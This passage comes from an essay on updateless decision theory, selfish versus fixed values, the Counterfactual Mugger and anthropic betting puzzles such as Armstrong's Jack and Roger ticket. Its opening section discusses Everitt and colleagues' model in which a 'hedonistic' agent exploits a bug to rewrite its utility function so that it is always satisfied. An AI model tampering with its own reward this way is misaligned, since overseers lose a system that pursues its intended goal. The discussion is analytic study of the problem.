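So far we have assumed that Ada judges a rewrite by her present utility function. Everitt and colleagues examined this assumption in a model of reward-maximising agents. In each cycle, the agent chooses both an action in the world and the policy or utility function it will have in the next cycle. They compared three ways of valuing the future.

| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Policy it expects to follow | What it does |
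|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | Gives itself a function that is always satisfied |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | Is indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it will have then | Makes only rewrites that do no harm by its present function |

Their example is a chess program that discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Utility lies between 0 and 1 in each cycle, and each cycle counts for γ times as much as the one before. If γ is 0.9, a constant 1 adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, the highest possible total, so the hedonistic agent uses the bug. Suppose honest play would earn 0.6 per cycle, and a program that no longer cares about winning would earn 0.1 under the original function. The realistic agent then compares totals of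 6 and 1 and leaves its function alone.

Everitt and colleagues proved that if a realistic agent's initial policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. They assumed that the agent knows exactly how each action would modify it, and that a modification can change its expected observations only by changing its actions.

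This theorem doesn't contradict Dai, because Omega breaks the second assumption. After heads, Omega pays Ada only if she has become a payer, even though her actions are the same either way. The theorem also covers only the history that actually happens, and allows a successor to act badly in histories it never reaches. After heads, Omega never asks Ada for the $100, but the prize depends on what she would do in the history where it does.

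The realistic agent does help explain what an observation-revised Ada would do. Everitt and colleagues note that if an agent's utility function changes as it learns, a realistic agent will want to become one whose function doesn't. Before the toss, Ada can foresee that learning the coin landed tails will make her stop caring about the Ada who saw heads. That would be a loss by her present utility function, so she prevents the function from changing. A hedonistic Ada wouldn't bother with Omega, since she could make herself value every outcome as highly as possible.

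### Successors that an updateless agent approves of

*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) uses a model in which outcomes may depend on whole policies, so it can represent the Counterfactual Mugger. The paper says that one agent trusts another if, given the chance to modify the other, it would not prefer to do so. The two may be the same agent at different moments. A property "tiles" if earlier versions of an agent trust later ones to keep it, as a pattern of tiles repeats across a floor. Like reflective consistency, trust is relative, and here it depends on which modifications are possible.

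Their simplest theorem is about the later form of UDT, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that expected utility depends only on an agent's effective behaviour. For example, the world must treat a robot that rewires its circuits with a soldering iron the same as one that only pretends to and then acts as if it had. Every policy that includes self-modification then has an equally good counterpart without it, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. If Ada follows this form of UDT and has a fixed utility function that counts her money in both outcomes, "become a payer, then pay" and "just pay" are both worth $4,950 to her.

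Demski and colleagues find this result unsatisfying because one calculation settles everything and no version of the agent has to trust another. In a more realistic case, the agent would trust its later self without being able to predict exactly what that self will do. They turn to Dai's first version of UDT, which uses the prior to choose one action at a time. As in the earlier choice between $10 and $20, it can settle for the smaller prize because it expects its counterpart to do the same. An agent with this problem would gain by rewriting itself.

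One of their theorems assumes that such failures don't occur. Another gets the same result from several more detailed assumptions. It assumes that each modification changes the agent's response to only one other observation and triggers no further modifications. The agent must know that its later self follows the same rule, though not what that self will choose. The actions that look best separately must also fit together, and fairness must hold for each modification. The proof runs roughly as follows.

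1. Forcing a later response is worth the same as behaving identically now and then giving that response freely.
2. This is worth no more than behaving in the best way now and giving the best later response.
3. The agent expects its later self to choose the best response unaided.
4. Forcing the response therefore gains nothing.

In step 3, the agent must value its later choice as highly as if it already knew the best response. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and regard this requirement as a serious weakness. They present the theorems as sketches for agents with unrealistic powers of reasoning.

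An updateless successor can still learn from evidence, and ignores it only to the extent that Omega does, as another of their examples shows. Omega picks a coin whose bias is equally likely to take any value, and lets you watch some trial tosses. It will ask for $10 if the final toss lands one way, and may give you $100 if it lands the other way. If Omega bases the gift on what you would do after the trial tosses you saw, you should use them and pay only if they put the chance of being asked below 10/11. Ten trial tosses that all landed on the asking side put that chance at 11/12, so you should refuse. Omega might instead set the chance of the gift equal to your overall probability of paying, averaged over all the trial tosses you might have seen. You should then pay whatever they showed, because agreeing to pay after any given series adds at least five times as much to the expected gift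 as to the expected cost.

All these theorems assume one prior and one utility function throughout, which Dai's selfish agents don't have. Today, Ada values paying tomorrow at $4,950, but under either design her later self will count paying as a loss once it has heard "tails". She cannot expect that self to choose what she now thinks best, so step 3 fails.

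## Whether selfishness or updating is at fault

Dai's two selfish designs also stop giving the heads outcome any weight once they hear that the coin landed tails. We can find out whether selfishness or this updating makes them refuse to pay Omega by changing one and keeping the other.

### An altruist who refuses and an egoist who pays

Suppose Ada's utility function never changes, and her utility is the total amount of money that reaches a malaria charity, whoever donates it. After tails, Omega asks her for $100 that she was about to donate, and will burn it if she pays. After heads, Omega would have sent the charity $10,000 if she would pay after tails. If Ada follows the updateful rule, she rules out heads when she hears "tails". She then compares the charity losing $100 with the charity losing nothing, and refuses, just as a selfish Ada would.

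When abramdemski and JoshuaFox explain why causal and evidential agents refuse Omega, they don't mention who the money is for. Who the money is for makes no difference in Demski and Garrabrant's card game either, since Alice would face the same trade-off if she were playing with a charity's money.

In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni considers Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. An imagined objector argues that your later self shares your values, and so also wants you to get the million dollars that goes to people who leave the small box. DiGiovanni agrees that the two selves share values, but they choose differently because they have different evidence. Your later self can see what is in the boxes, so leaving the small one can no longer make the million more likely.

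The altruist's refusal depends on Nesov's stipulation that the coin lands the same way in almost all branches of reality. In the discussion under *Where do selfish values come from?*, one commenter suggested that AIXI would pay if its goal were to maximise revenue across all its copies in the multiverse. Similarly, if the coin were quantum, there would be a real charity in the heads branch, and an altruistic Ada in the tails branch would have no reason to ignore it. If she also took her own payment as evidence of what Omega had predicted, paying would be worth the usual $4,950 to her. A selfish Ada would still refuse, because the prize would go to someone in another branch. Another commenter replied that Omega could base the toss on whether the quadrillionth digit of pi is odd or even. That digit is the same in every branch, so the updateful altruist would refuse again.

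Suppose Ada is selfish but doesn't update. Her utility is only the total reward she herself receives. She chooses a whole policy using her prior and then follows it, and her hypotheses let the prize depend on that policy. Paying is worth the usual $4,950 to her, so she pays. The refusal therefore comes from updating, and selfishness is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

One participant in an online discussion argued that the whole dispute over functional decision theory, a variant of UDT, is about values. Its supporters, they said, value all their copies equally, while causal theorists care only about the copy they find themselves to be, so asking which of them is more rational is mostly a question about words. Dai thought this difference in values helped to explain why many people find UDT counterintuitive, but denied that the dispute was about words.

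Another reader objected that a decision theory doesn't specify what an agent values. In a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins, a functional agent that cares only about its own prison term still cooperates, because its twin will make the same decision. The first participant accepted this, but limited the claim to problems in which one copy makes itself worse off to benefit another. The Counterfactual Mugger is such a problem, but Ada, who is altruistic and has no special concern for any copy of herself, still refuses to pay. We could describe her as indifferent to worlds she has ruled out, since that leads to the same choice as conditioning, but it would be strange to call that indifference selfish.

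### The copying case

One commenter told Dai that the Counterfactual Mugger seemed to have no right answer, and asked whether it was the only objection to perception-based utility. Dai replied with a related objection that may be easier to accept. Ada is about to be copied, and thinks she is equally likely to become either copy. After the copying, one copy chooses between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other.

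| Choice | Value to Ada before the copying | Value afterwards to the copy that chooses |
|---|---|---|
| One unit for itself | 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5 | 1 |
| Two units for the other copy | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2 = 1 | 0 |

With perception-based utility, Ada would therefore want to turn herself into some other kind of agent before the copying.

This case has no coin toss, so there is no lost branch to ignore. Ada knows in advance everything that will happen, and the copy that chooses learns only which copy it is. Like Lewis's two gods, it can know every fact about its world without knowing this. If Ada had fixed values that counted both copies equally, learning this wouldn't affect the copy's choice, and it would give the two units away even if it followed the updateful rule. The egoist changes its mind because "me" refers to both copies beforehand and only one afterwards.

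It matters that only one copy chooses, because if both did, the outcome would depend on their decision theory as well as their selfishness. They would be playing the Prisoner's Dilemma from the previous section, with the same payoffs, and an evidential egoist would give, since its own choice would be evidence that the other copy was giving too.

Hyperbolic discounting is a more familiar inconsistency that also comes from changing values. abramdemski and JoshuaFox note that replacing it with exponential discounting removes the inconsistency. They present causal and evidential agents' refusal to pay Omega as an inconsistency with a different cause.

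The next table combines the two traits. It assumes that fixed values count both copies and count money after either result of the toss. It also assumes that an updateless agent judges its policy by the values it has at the start.

| | Updateful rule | Updateless rule |
|---|---|---|
| **Indexical values** | Refuses Omega; keeps the one unit | Pays Omega; gives the two units |
| **Fixed values** | Refuses Omega; gives the two units | Pays Omega; gives the two units |

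An agent's response to Omega depends only on whether it is updateful or updateless. In the copying case, an agent keeps the unit only if it is both selfish and updateful, so either giving it fixed values or making it updateless would change its choice. The copying case can therefore show whether an agent is selfish if the agent decides afresh after the copying, but not if it chose its policy beforehand. Demski and colleagues' theorem about agents that never strictly prefer to modify themselves applies to updateless agents with fixed values.

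Observation-revised utility is harder to classify, because it combines the updateless rule with values that change. An agent with this design refuses Omega and keeps the one unit. It has stopped caring about two groups: people in worlds where nobody has made its observation, and people in its own world who have observed something different. The Counterfactual Mugger tests for indifference to the first group, and the copying case to the second. A designer could build an agent indifferent only to the first group, which would refuse Omega and give away the two units, as an updateful altruist does.

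### Fixed values can fail too

Dai's 2023 post complains that UDT merely assumes indexical values away, and also says that these values are not reflectively consistent. One reader asked whether nonindexical values are also inconsistent if the agent is updateful. They are, because before the toss an updateful altruist would want to become an agent that pays, since the change would be worth $4,950 to the charity.

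An updateful altruist even goes wrong on some problems that an updateful egoist gets right. In another discussion, Dai described an experiment with 100 people and a fair coin. The experimenters tell 99 of them how the coin landed and tell the remaining one the opposite. Suppose Ada hears "heads", and everyone who hears "heads" can buy a ticket that pays $1 if the coin landed heads. Ada's probability for heads is now 0.99.

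- **If she is selfish,** she pays up to $0.99 for the ticket. She would have chosen the same limit before the toss.
- **If she is an impartial altruist who reasons evidentially,** she takes her own purchase as evidence that everyone who heard "heads" buys. At a price of x, 99 people then gain 1 − x each if the coin landed heads, and one person loses x if it landed tails. She buys when 0.99 × 99 × (1 − x) > 0.01 × x, which means at any price below about $0.9999.

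Before the toss, the altruist would also have set the limit at $0.99. At a price of $0.995, her rule loses the group 25 cents on average, because she counts the 99 people twice, once in her probability for heads and again in the number of winners. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* notes that objections of this kind to updateful evidential agents depend on whether the agent is altruistic or selfish. In this case, only the altruist has a reason to rewrite herself.

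Removing indexical values is therefore not enough to make an agent reflectively consistent. In another reply to Dai, a reader questioned whether it is necessary. Perhaps only some kinds of indexical values are inconsistent, and nobody has yet thought of a consistent kind that suits human beings. The reader suggested that anyone unsure whether they are the original or a copy should follow the original's interests. In Dai's copying case, the original would keep the one unit if it had the choice, and the duplicate would give the original two. If Ada cared only about the original before the copying, she would approve of both choices. The reader wasn't sure that such values counted as indexical, but thought they could still be selfish in the everyday sense. This is a lot to expect of the duplicate, who remembers the same life as the original but whose interests are given no weight.

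Agents can also depart from their own best plan without being selfish or learning anything new. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* discusses Newcomb Insurance, a case from Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*. A reliable predictor has put $100 in a closed box if it predicted that Ada would take only that box. A second box is empty, and she may take one or both. Before she looks inside, she must bet on whether the predictor was right. If she bets that it was right, she wins $25 or loses $75. If she bets that it was wrong, she wins $75 or loses $25.

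| Plan | Total if it foresaw one box | Total if it foresaw both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box, bet that it was right | $125 | −$75 |
| Take one box, bet that it was wrong | $75 | $75 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was right | $25 | $25 |
| Take both boxes, bet that it was wrong | $175 | −$25 |

When Ada bets, she is almost certain that the predictor was right, and she bets accordingly. But whatever the predictor foresaw, the fourth plan beats the first and the second beats the third. If Ada, reasoning causally, could choose a whole plan at once, she would therefore reject the first and third plans, which both include the bet she is going to make. Her desires stay the same and she learns nothing relevant between the two choices. *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)* explains the conflict by the fact that a planner would control both choices, while Ada controls only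 one at each stage.

Causal reasoning can also contribute to an agent's refusing to pay Omega. Once Omega has examined a causal agent, the agent refuses even if it ignores the result of the toss. Cooper and colleagues give an extreme example for Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor works from the agent's DNA at birth. A causal agent would then favour taking both boxes at any time after being born, even if it gave up updating.

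Dai and DiGiovanni returned to the two traits in 2024, in the discussion under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*. Dai imagined an agent whose later self would act against its present preferences because that self updates, has indexical values, or both. Dai thought such an agent should remove both traits if it can. Dai expected most agents in the universe to descend from agents that had done this, so almost none would update, which seemed strange to Dai if updating is correct. As a possible answer, Dai suggested that updating is correct for agents with indexical values, and that we happen to be among the few who have them.

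DiGiovanni saw no mystery. Most agents would not update because their predecessors had bound them not to, and DiGiovanni had no such predecessor. DiGiovanni also didn't care about counterfactual worlds when the real one had problems to fix. An altruist could refuse Omega for the same reason, so the case for updating doesn't have to rest on selfishness.

### Before opening one's eyes

Selfishness matters more when an agent may be a simulation. In a problem called Bomb, Ada must take one of two boxes. The right box costs $100. The left box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if the predictor foresaw that she would take the right one. Suppose the predictor predicts her choice by running a simulation of her that sees a bomb in the left box. Ada sees a bomb there.

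Dai described how someone with indexically selfish values would reason. If she is in the simulation, it will end as soon as she chooses, so her choice doesn't matter to her. If she is real, taking the left box will kill her, so she should take the right box.

Fixed values can change Ada's choice even if her beliefs stay the same. Suppose she is 99.9999% sure that she is the simulation and values the real Ada's life at $10 million. If she cares about the real Ada whichever of the two she is, taking the left box almost certainly saves $100, because it keeps the real box free of a bomb. It also has a one-in-a-million chance of costing $10 million, or $10 on average, so the left box is better by about $90. If she is indexically selfish, only the average loss of $10 counts, and she takes the right box.

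One participant pointed out that, before opening her eyes, even the selfish person would want to commit herself to taking the left box. Taking the right box, the supposedly correct answer, would then just result from failing to make a useful commitment. Dai agreed, but said she could reply that she hadn't made that commitment and that taking the right box was rational given her values. He didn't know how to answer her without showing that those values are somehow wrong. The other participant conceded that taking the right box would be rational for her.

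The participant then asked whether she could adopt UDT from that moment on, with a utility function that counts only copies who saw the bomb without having bound themselves. She would still take the right box. Dai found nothing wrong with this, but said she would then be selfish in a different and perhaps alien way. She might want to think about that for much longer before committing, and she probably couldn't make the commitment binding without future technology.

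### Caring a little about the other branch

At Nesov's stakes, Ada pays after hearing "tails" if she still counts each dollar in the heads outcome as more than one cent. More generally, if the prize is G dollars and she counts each of them as k dollars, where k is between 0 and 1, she pays when k is greater than 100/G. The smaller the prize, the more she must care about the heads outcome to pay.

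| Prize after heads | Value of a policy of paying, before the toss | Ada pays if k is above |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $4,950 | 0.01 |
| $1,000 | $450 | 0.1 |
| $200 | $50 | 0.5 |
| $101 | $0.50 | about 0.99 |

For any k between 0 and 1, Ada would have accepted prizes between $100 and 100/k dollars before the toss but refuses them afterwards. At the top of this range, her refusal costs her an average of 50/k − 50 dollars, calculated before the toss. That is $50 if k is 0.5 and about $5.56 if k is 0.9. Partial concern therefore makes a rewrite less valuable to her, but the rewrite is worthless for every possible prize only if k is 1.

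Concern for other people in the same world is a separate quantity. In the copying case, if the copy that chooses values the other copy's pleasure at a fraction s of its own, it gives the two units away only when s is above 0.5, because 2s must exceed the one unit it could keep. If both k and s are 0.02, Ada pays Omega the standard $100 but keeps the one unit.

Dai has also suggested splitting the utility function into a part that concerns other people and never updates, and a part that concerns oneself and changes with each observation. Suppose Ada values a stranger's dollar at two cents, whichever way the coin landed. Once she hears "tails", she counts the Ada who saw heads as a stranger. That Ada's $10,000 is worth $200 to her, or $100 after weighting by one half, while paying costs her $50 after the same weighting. She therefore pays Omega out of general benevolence, although before the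 toss she wanted the prize for herself. If the prize were $101, it would be worth about $1 to her after weighting, and she would refuse.

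## Selfishness written as a fixed utility over possible worlds

If Ada mixes benevolence with self-interest, part of her utility function still changes when she hears "tails". In Dai's second design in *Where do selfish values come from?*, the whole utility function stays fixed, and so does its description of the agent. That description has to work in worlds that never came about, including worlds where nobody fits it exactly.

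One way to write such a function is

U(w) = Σ{i} λ(i, w) × (the money that person i gets in world w),

where λ(i, w) is a number from 0 to 1 for how far person i counts as "me" in world w. An impartial altruist sets λ to 1 for everybody, and an egoist sets it to 0 for almost everybody. Either way, λ doesn't depend on what the agent has observed, so an updateless Ada needs a value for every person in every world that her prior allows.

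### Who counts after heads

Only one of these values affects Ada's response to the mugger's offer. Let λ be 1 for the Ada who sees tails and h for the Ada who sees heads. At Nesov's stakes, Ada pays if h is above 0.01, the same threshold as for partial concern. She therefore pays if h is 1. If h is 0, she refuses because a policy of paying is worth −$50.

An Ada whose h is 0 is reflectively consistent. The day before the toss, she already values paying at −$50, so she has no reason to make herself into someone who pays. The theorem by Demski and colleagues about agents that choose a whole policy with fixed values applies to her as much as to an Ada who pays. An observation-revised Ada also refuses after tails, but before the toss she wants to prevent that refusal.

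But this consistent refuser is selfish in an unusual way. Suppose that the day before the toss, a bookmaker offers her one cent after tails in return for all her savings after heads. She accepts, because money after heads is worth nothing to her. People who buy insurance or hedge their bets care about themselves in both outcomes, so their h is close to 1, and if their utility function is fixed, h stays there after the coin lands. If Ada's fixed selfish function matches ordinary prudence, she therefore pays Omega, at least for tosses she could have bet on.

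Prudence can't guide Ada on matters settled before she existed. In Fallenstein's blue-sky case, nobody could have hedged against a green sky, so nothing Ada has done shows whether a person under a green sky counts as her. Ada would pay if a designer set λ for that person to 1 and refuse if the designer set it to 0, and she would be reflectively consistent either way.

### One ticket, two prices

In 2014 Armstrong analyzed a case in which a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads or two if it lands tails, each in a separate room. The rooms look alike, and nobody learns how the coin landed or whether anyone else exists. The machine offers everyone it creates a ticket that costs x dollars and pays $1 if the coin landed tails. What is the most a selfish person should pay for the ticket?

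Armstrong calls the two people in the tails world Jack and Roger. After heads, the machine creates just one of them, with equal chances. Jack could use either of two rules for "me":

- **Same-person rule:** only Jack counts, so a world without Jack is worth zero.
- **Closest-person rule:** Jack counts wherever he exists, and in a world without him, the person most like him counts instead.

Jack and Roger are exact copies in the same situation, so either both would buy the ticket or neither would.

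| World | Probability | Value to Jack of buying, same-person rule | Value to Jack of buying, closest-person rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Jack exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Roger exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Expected value | | 0.5 − 0.75x | 0.5 − x |
| Highest acceptable price | | 2/3 | 1/2 |

At a price of 60 cents, buying is worth 5 cents under the same-person rule and −10 cents under the closest-person rule. The difference comes entirely from the world where only Roger exists. The break-even prices under the two rules match the odds given by the self-indication and self-sampling assumptions, but Jack uses only the ordinary probabilities of the three worlds and assigns no credence to being any particular observer.

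The same-person rule is natural if you think of Jack and Roger as two people who happen to be alike. Armstrong defends the closest-person rule by arguing that their names are only labels. The machine makes identical people, so it is hard to see how "I am the only person" differs from "an exact copy of me is the only person". If somebody told you that your friend was a perfect copy of a friend who had never existed, you would probably not treat him any differently.

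If Jack gives a lone Roger a fraction s of the weight he gives himself, the most he will pay is between these two prices. It is 2/(3 + s) dollars, or about 57 cents when s is one half.

### Does ordinary selfishness choose?

Armstrong concluded that it is pointless to argue about which price is truly selfish. Ordinary selfishness means caring about one continuous, slowly changing line of future selves, and not about other people. In worlds with just one such line, this definition determines what a selfish person wants, and the two rules agree. Both rules are legitimate ways to extend ordinary selfishness to worlds with copies or worlds where the person never existed, because the definition doesn't cover those cases.

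On this view, each theory of personal identity corresponds to a choice of λ. Someone who thinks identity follows the body sets λ to 1 for whoever has that body. Someone who thinks it follows memory and character would happily step into a teleporter that scans travellers, builds copies elsewhere and destroys the originals. On another theory, you cease to exist if you are duplicated, so λ is 0 for both duplicates. Armstrong finds that theory mildly ridiculous, but it still gives definite preferences.

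Treating identity as a matter of values also removes an old puzzle about memory. A student pays a library fine. As a middle-aged lawyer she remembers paying it, and as an old woman she remembers her career but nothing of her youth. If identity follows memory, the student is the lawyer and the lawyer is the old woman, but the old woman is not the student. Preferences can follow this pattern without contradiction, though it is inelegant. The student can care about all three while the old woman cares only about herself and the lawyer.

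One reader objected that two extensions of ordinary selfishness can agree on every familiar case without being equally good. Similarly, people who agree that sparrows, crows and pigeons are birds may disagree about the first penguin they see, because it doesn't fly, yet one answer may be best. This is a fair objection to concluding that there is no basis for choosing between the extensions just because ordinary selfishness doesn't provide one, but it doesn't establish which extension is better.

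Another reader distrusted the closest-person rule because Jack might have no close match in some world, or two equally close ones. The reader also found it odd to care about a lookalike only in worlds where you don't exist. Armstrong replied that the rule describes a set of values, which people may already have, and doesn't say what anyone should value. If you were duplicated, and one duplicate joined a silly religion while the other lived as you would wish, you might well decide that the second was the real you and do everything for that one. The philosopher Robert Nozick's "closest continuer" theory of identity is similar. The reader granted that this made some intuitive sense.

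If the machine makes one person after heads, the same-person rule needs some fact that makes that person Jack and not Roger. In some versions of the story, the person's body or room might settle this. But if the names are only labels, the table's first two rows describe the same world, and the rule cannot treat them differently.

### The Jack and Roger argument

Another argument is meant to show that paying only 50 cents is a mistake. It concerns someone who cares about his own happiness, averaged over everyone he could be given what he knows. Before he learns his name, buying the ticket for x is worth −x to him after heads and 1 − x after tails, so he pays up to 1/2.

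Then he learns that he is Jack, and the world where only Roger exists no longer matters to him. That leaves a probability of 1/2 for tails and 1/4 for heads, or odds of two to one, so he now pays up to 2/3. He would pay the same if he learned that he was Roger. At a price of 55 cents, he refuses the ticket before learning his name, even though he knows he will want it whichever name he hears. In the Counterfactual Mugger, the Ada who pays at least makes the other Ada richer, but here refusing is a loss by both Jack's standards and Roger's.

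Armstrong first replied that the problem disappears if Jack treats the two men's decisions as linked. Armstrong added that the 2/3 side has a similar problem with anything that benefits both men, such as a film they can both watch. Someone who adds up the benefits to everyone he might be would count the film twice before learning his name and once afterwards. The argument's proposer doubted that this was a real paradox, because neither man would get his film unless both chose to provide it if their decisions are linked.

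After going through the numbers again, Armstrong found a different fault. The man in the argument averages over people in the tails world, which leads towards 1/2, but he also ignores worlds without him, which leads towards 2/3. Before he learns his name, the lone person after heads counts in full. Afterwards, that person counts in full if he is Jack and not at all if he is Roger, which is one half on average. If he had counted for one half all along, the ticket would have been worth

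0.5 × 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x) = 0.5 − 0.75x,

and the price would have been 2/3 both before and after. No fixed λ gives 1/2 before and 2/3 after in the way the argument requires. The proposer agreed that the argument defeats only this particular kind of egoist, not everyone who would pay 1/2.

The closest-person rule can survive the argument, but only if Jack also has a reason to think that he and Roger will choose alike. Under the rule, Jack still cares about a lone Roger after he learns his own name. If he expects Roger to choose as he does, buying is still worth 0.5 − x, and his price stays at 1/2. If he thinks Roger's choice is independent of his own, his purchase cannot affect the world where only Roger exists, and he pays up to 2/3. At 55 cents, Jack would most like to buy a ticket himself and have Roger refuse one, while Roger would like the reverse.

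Under observation-revised utility, Jack's maximum price for the ticket is the same before and after he learns his name. Before they learn their names, both people in the tails world have made the same observations, so Jack adds their gains together. The ticket is worth 0.5 × (−x) + 0.5 × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 1.5x, and he pays up to 2/3. Once he hears "Jack", he cares only about himself and still pays up to 2/3. An agent can therefore pass this test and still refuse the Counterfactual Mugger.

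### Anthropic decision theory

Armstrong's own derivation of the price of 1/2 used anthropic decision theory, a version of UDT for problems where agents don't know which observer they are. Armstrong defines a linking as a restriction on the combinations of choices that two agents might make, and calls it self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it. Jack and Roger reason alike when they believe the same linking, so a shared belief that they will choose alike comes true, and a shared belief that they will choose differently turns out false. An agent that follows the theory adopts self-confirming linkings with anyone who does the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds.

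This is easiest to apply when the copies want the same thing. Someone who cares about the copies' total welfare pays up to 2/3, because tails creates two winners, while someone who cares about their average welfare pays up to 1/2. In either case, we can imagine an original person who chooses a price before the toss and binds the copies to it.

Selfish copies have indexical values, so they don't want the same thing. Armstrong compares them to two nationalists who both say "my country, right or wrong" but live in different countries. The copies can't rely on commitments here, because the theory lets agents bind only later selves that share their preferences. Armstrong therefore adds the principle that if two problems have the same set-up, the same possible linked choices and the same utilities for each agent, the agents should make the same choices in both. A causal theorist could object that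 this assumes evidential reasoning. Armstrong replies that we can think of the principle as a deal that selfish agents would want everyone to keep.

The original version of the theory used this principle to treat selfish people as if they cared about average welfare. Buying gives a selfish person −x after heads and 1 − x after tails, and it changes average welfare by the same amounts. Selfish people should therefore pay up to 1/2.

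Dai objected to this step with an experiment in which 99 of 100 people hear the true result of a coin toss. Suppose a ticket costs x dollars and pays $1 on heads. Among those who hear "heads", buyers gain an average of 1 − x if the coin landed heads and lose an average of x if it landed tails. By Armstrong's principle, a selfish person who hears "heads" should pay at most 50 cents, even though the report is 99% reliable.

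Writing out λ shows what went wrong. All 100 people exist whichever way the coin lands. If "me" is one particular person, the report is good evidence for her, and she pays up to 99 cents, as under ordinary updating. If "me" means whoever hears "heads", averaged over everyone who does, the agent pays only up to 50 cents. The rule for "me" can therefore determine whether a selfish agent learns anything from the report.

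Dai also asked what happens if we tell a selfish person that she is in Room 1 and offer her a ticket that pays $1 after heads. We assume that a lone person is always in Room 1. Armstrong answered that, before hearing her room number, she would commit to paying up to 2/3, because after tails she has an even chance of being in the other room and paying nothing. Hearing "Room 1" changes her utility as well as her information, because she now cares only about the person in that room, and she will pay only up to 1/2.

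With a fixed λ and linked choices, her price is the same before and after the news. It is 1/2 under the same-person rule. Under the closest-person rule it is 2/3, because she also counts the winnings of a lone lookalike after heads. For the original ticket, the two prices were the other way round, so neither rule makes an egoist more willing to gamble in general.

### The gnome in the cell

The best-developed challenge to the price of 1/2 is *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* (2014), by a forum user called Beluga. Beluga puts a gnome in each of two rooms before the machine tosses its coin. If a person appears in a gnome's room, the gnome adopts that person's goals. A person is certain to appear there after tails and has a one-half chance of appearing after heads, so a gnome that sees a person gives tails a probability of 2/3 and advises a selfish person to pay up to 2/3. The gnome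 existed all along, so this is ordinary Bayesian updating, and Beluga saw no reason for the person to ignore its advice.

The same method gives bad advice to altruists. If Jack cares about total welfare, his gnome counts both the raised probability of tails and the second winner, and it recommends paying up to 4/5. If he cares about average welfare, it recommends 2/3. Both are higher than the prices an altruist would have chosen before the toss. Beluga argues that a gnome serving altruists should care about people from the start, even if its own room stays empty. It then recommends 2/3 for total welfare and 1/2 for average welfare. A gnome serving egoists has nobody to care about if its room is empty, so Beluga left its advice at 2/3.

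In the discussion, one participant proposed a gnome that adopts the goals of the nearest person if its own room is empty. Its advice to an egoist is worth 0.25 × (−x) + 0.25 × (−x) + 0.5 × (1 − x), and the price falls to 1/2. Another participant objected that this gnome cares about worlds the selfish person doesn't care about. The objection holds if that person follows the same-person rule, but not if they follow the closest-person rule. The two gnomes reproduce the two columns of the ticket table, so we can't use them to decide between the rules.

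Armstrong also supported 1/2 by modelling selfishness as an equal mixture of concern for total welfare and hatred of one's copy. The concerned half values the ticket at 1 − 1.5x. In the hating half, the two people's gains cancel out after tails and the lone person loses x after heads, which comes to −0.5x. The average is 0.5 − x, so Jack would pay up to 1/2. But this result again depends on what Jack wants in a world without him. The calculation assumes that a hateful Jack is sorry when a lone Roger loses money. If Jack hates Roger in that world too, Roger's loss pleases him, the hating half comes to zero, and Jack would pay up to 2/3.

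Beluga also tried arguing the other side, as an egoist who would pay the Counterfactual Mugger but no more than 50 cents for the ticket. In this argument, the person who sees heads and the person who sees tails share a past self, so money that passes from one to the other still goes to someone the egoist feels close to. Two people whom the machine might have created share no past self, so the egoist feels no closer to someone who might have been in the same room than to someone in the next room.

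A participant replied that a shared past explains why an agent would want to be consistent over time, but not what makes it selfish. A selfish agent must also decide how much to care about each person it might turn out to be. If it averages over them, learning its room number raises its price for the ticket from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the number has no bearing on the ticket. This is the Jack and Roger argument with rooms instead of names.

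Beluga suggested that the best way to turn "What is the probability of tails?" into a practical question is to ask at what odds a selfish person should bet. If both of Armstrong's rules are acceptable, the betting question has at least two answers.

By 2017, Armstrong had built both answers into the theory. A "physically" selfish agent follows the same-person rule and pays up to 2/3. A "psychologically" selfish agent follows the closest-person rule and pays up to 1/2. The physically selfish agent's expected utility from buying the ticket is exactly half that of an agent who cares about total welfare, so both break even at the same price. Their prices differ if each agent also gives equal weight to average welfare. The agent who cares about total welfare then pays up to 60 cents, and the physically selfish agent pays up to about 57.

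Both kinds of agent pay the Counterfactual Mugger, because the Ada who saw heads has the same body and almost the same mind as the Ada who saw tails. Armstrong adds in a footnote that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents that can change their definition of it will want to. This is true of an egoist who works out again who "me" is after being copied, but it doesn't follow for an updateless agent with a fixed λ, because that agent judges any new definition by the one it already has.

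## Whether refusing to pay is irrational

Before the toss, an Ada with either of Dai's selfish designs would turn herself into an agent that pays Omega. Dai counts this against the designs. Someone who wants to show that refusing is irrational could argue as follows:

1. If Ada had expected Omega's offer before the toss, she would have chosen to become a payer.
2. A rational decision procedure would not choose to replace itself.
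3. So it is irrational for Ada to refuse after tails.

The argument moves from a premise about Ada's procedure to a conclusion about her act. Ada wants to replace her procedure because, if the coin lands heads, Omega rewards agents who would have paid after tails. Once the coin has landed tails, refusing does her no harm. A disposition can be worth getting rid of even if every act it leads to is the best one available at the time. The argument therefore needs the further assumption that an act is irrational if it comes from a procedure that fails the condition in the second premise. People who think Ada should refuse will reject that assumption, and they can question both premises as well.

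### Would she have chosen to become a payer?

The first premise is true under either design, given the earlier conditions on Ada's hypotheses and on when Omega examines her. But in Nesov's problem she hadn't heard of the game before the toss, so she never faced this choice. We don't usually hold people to contracts they would have signed if offered, and in the blue-sky case nobody was ever in a position to sign one.

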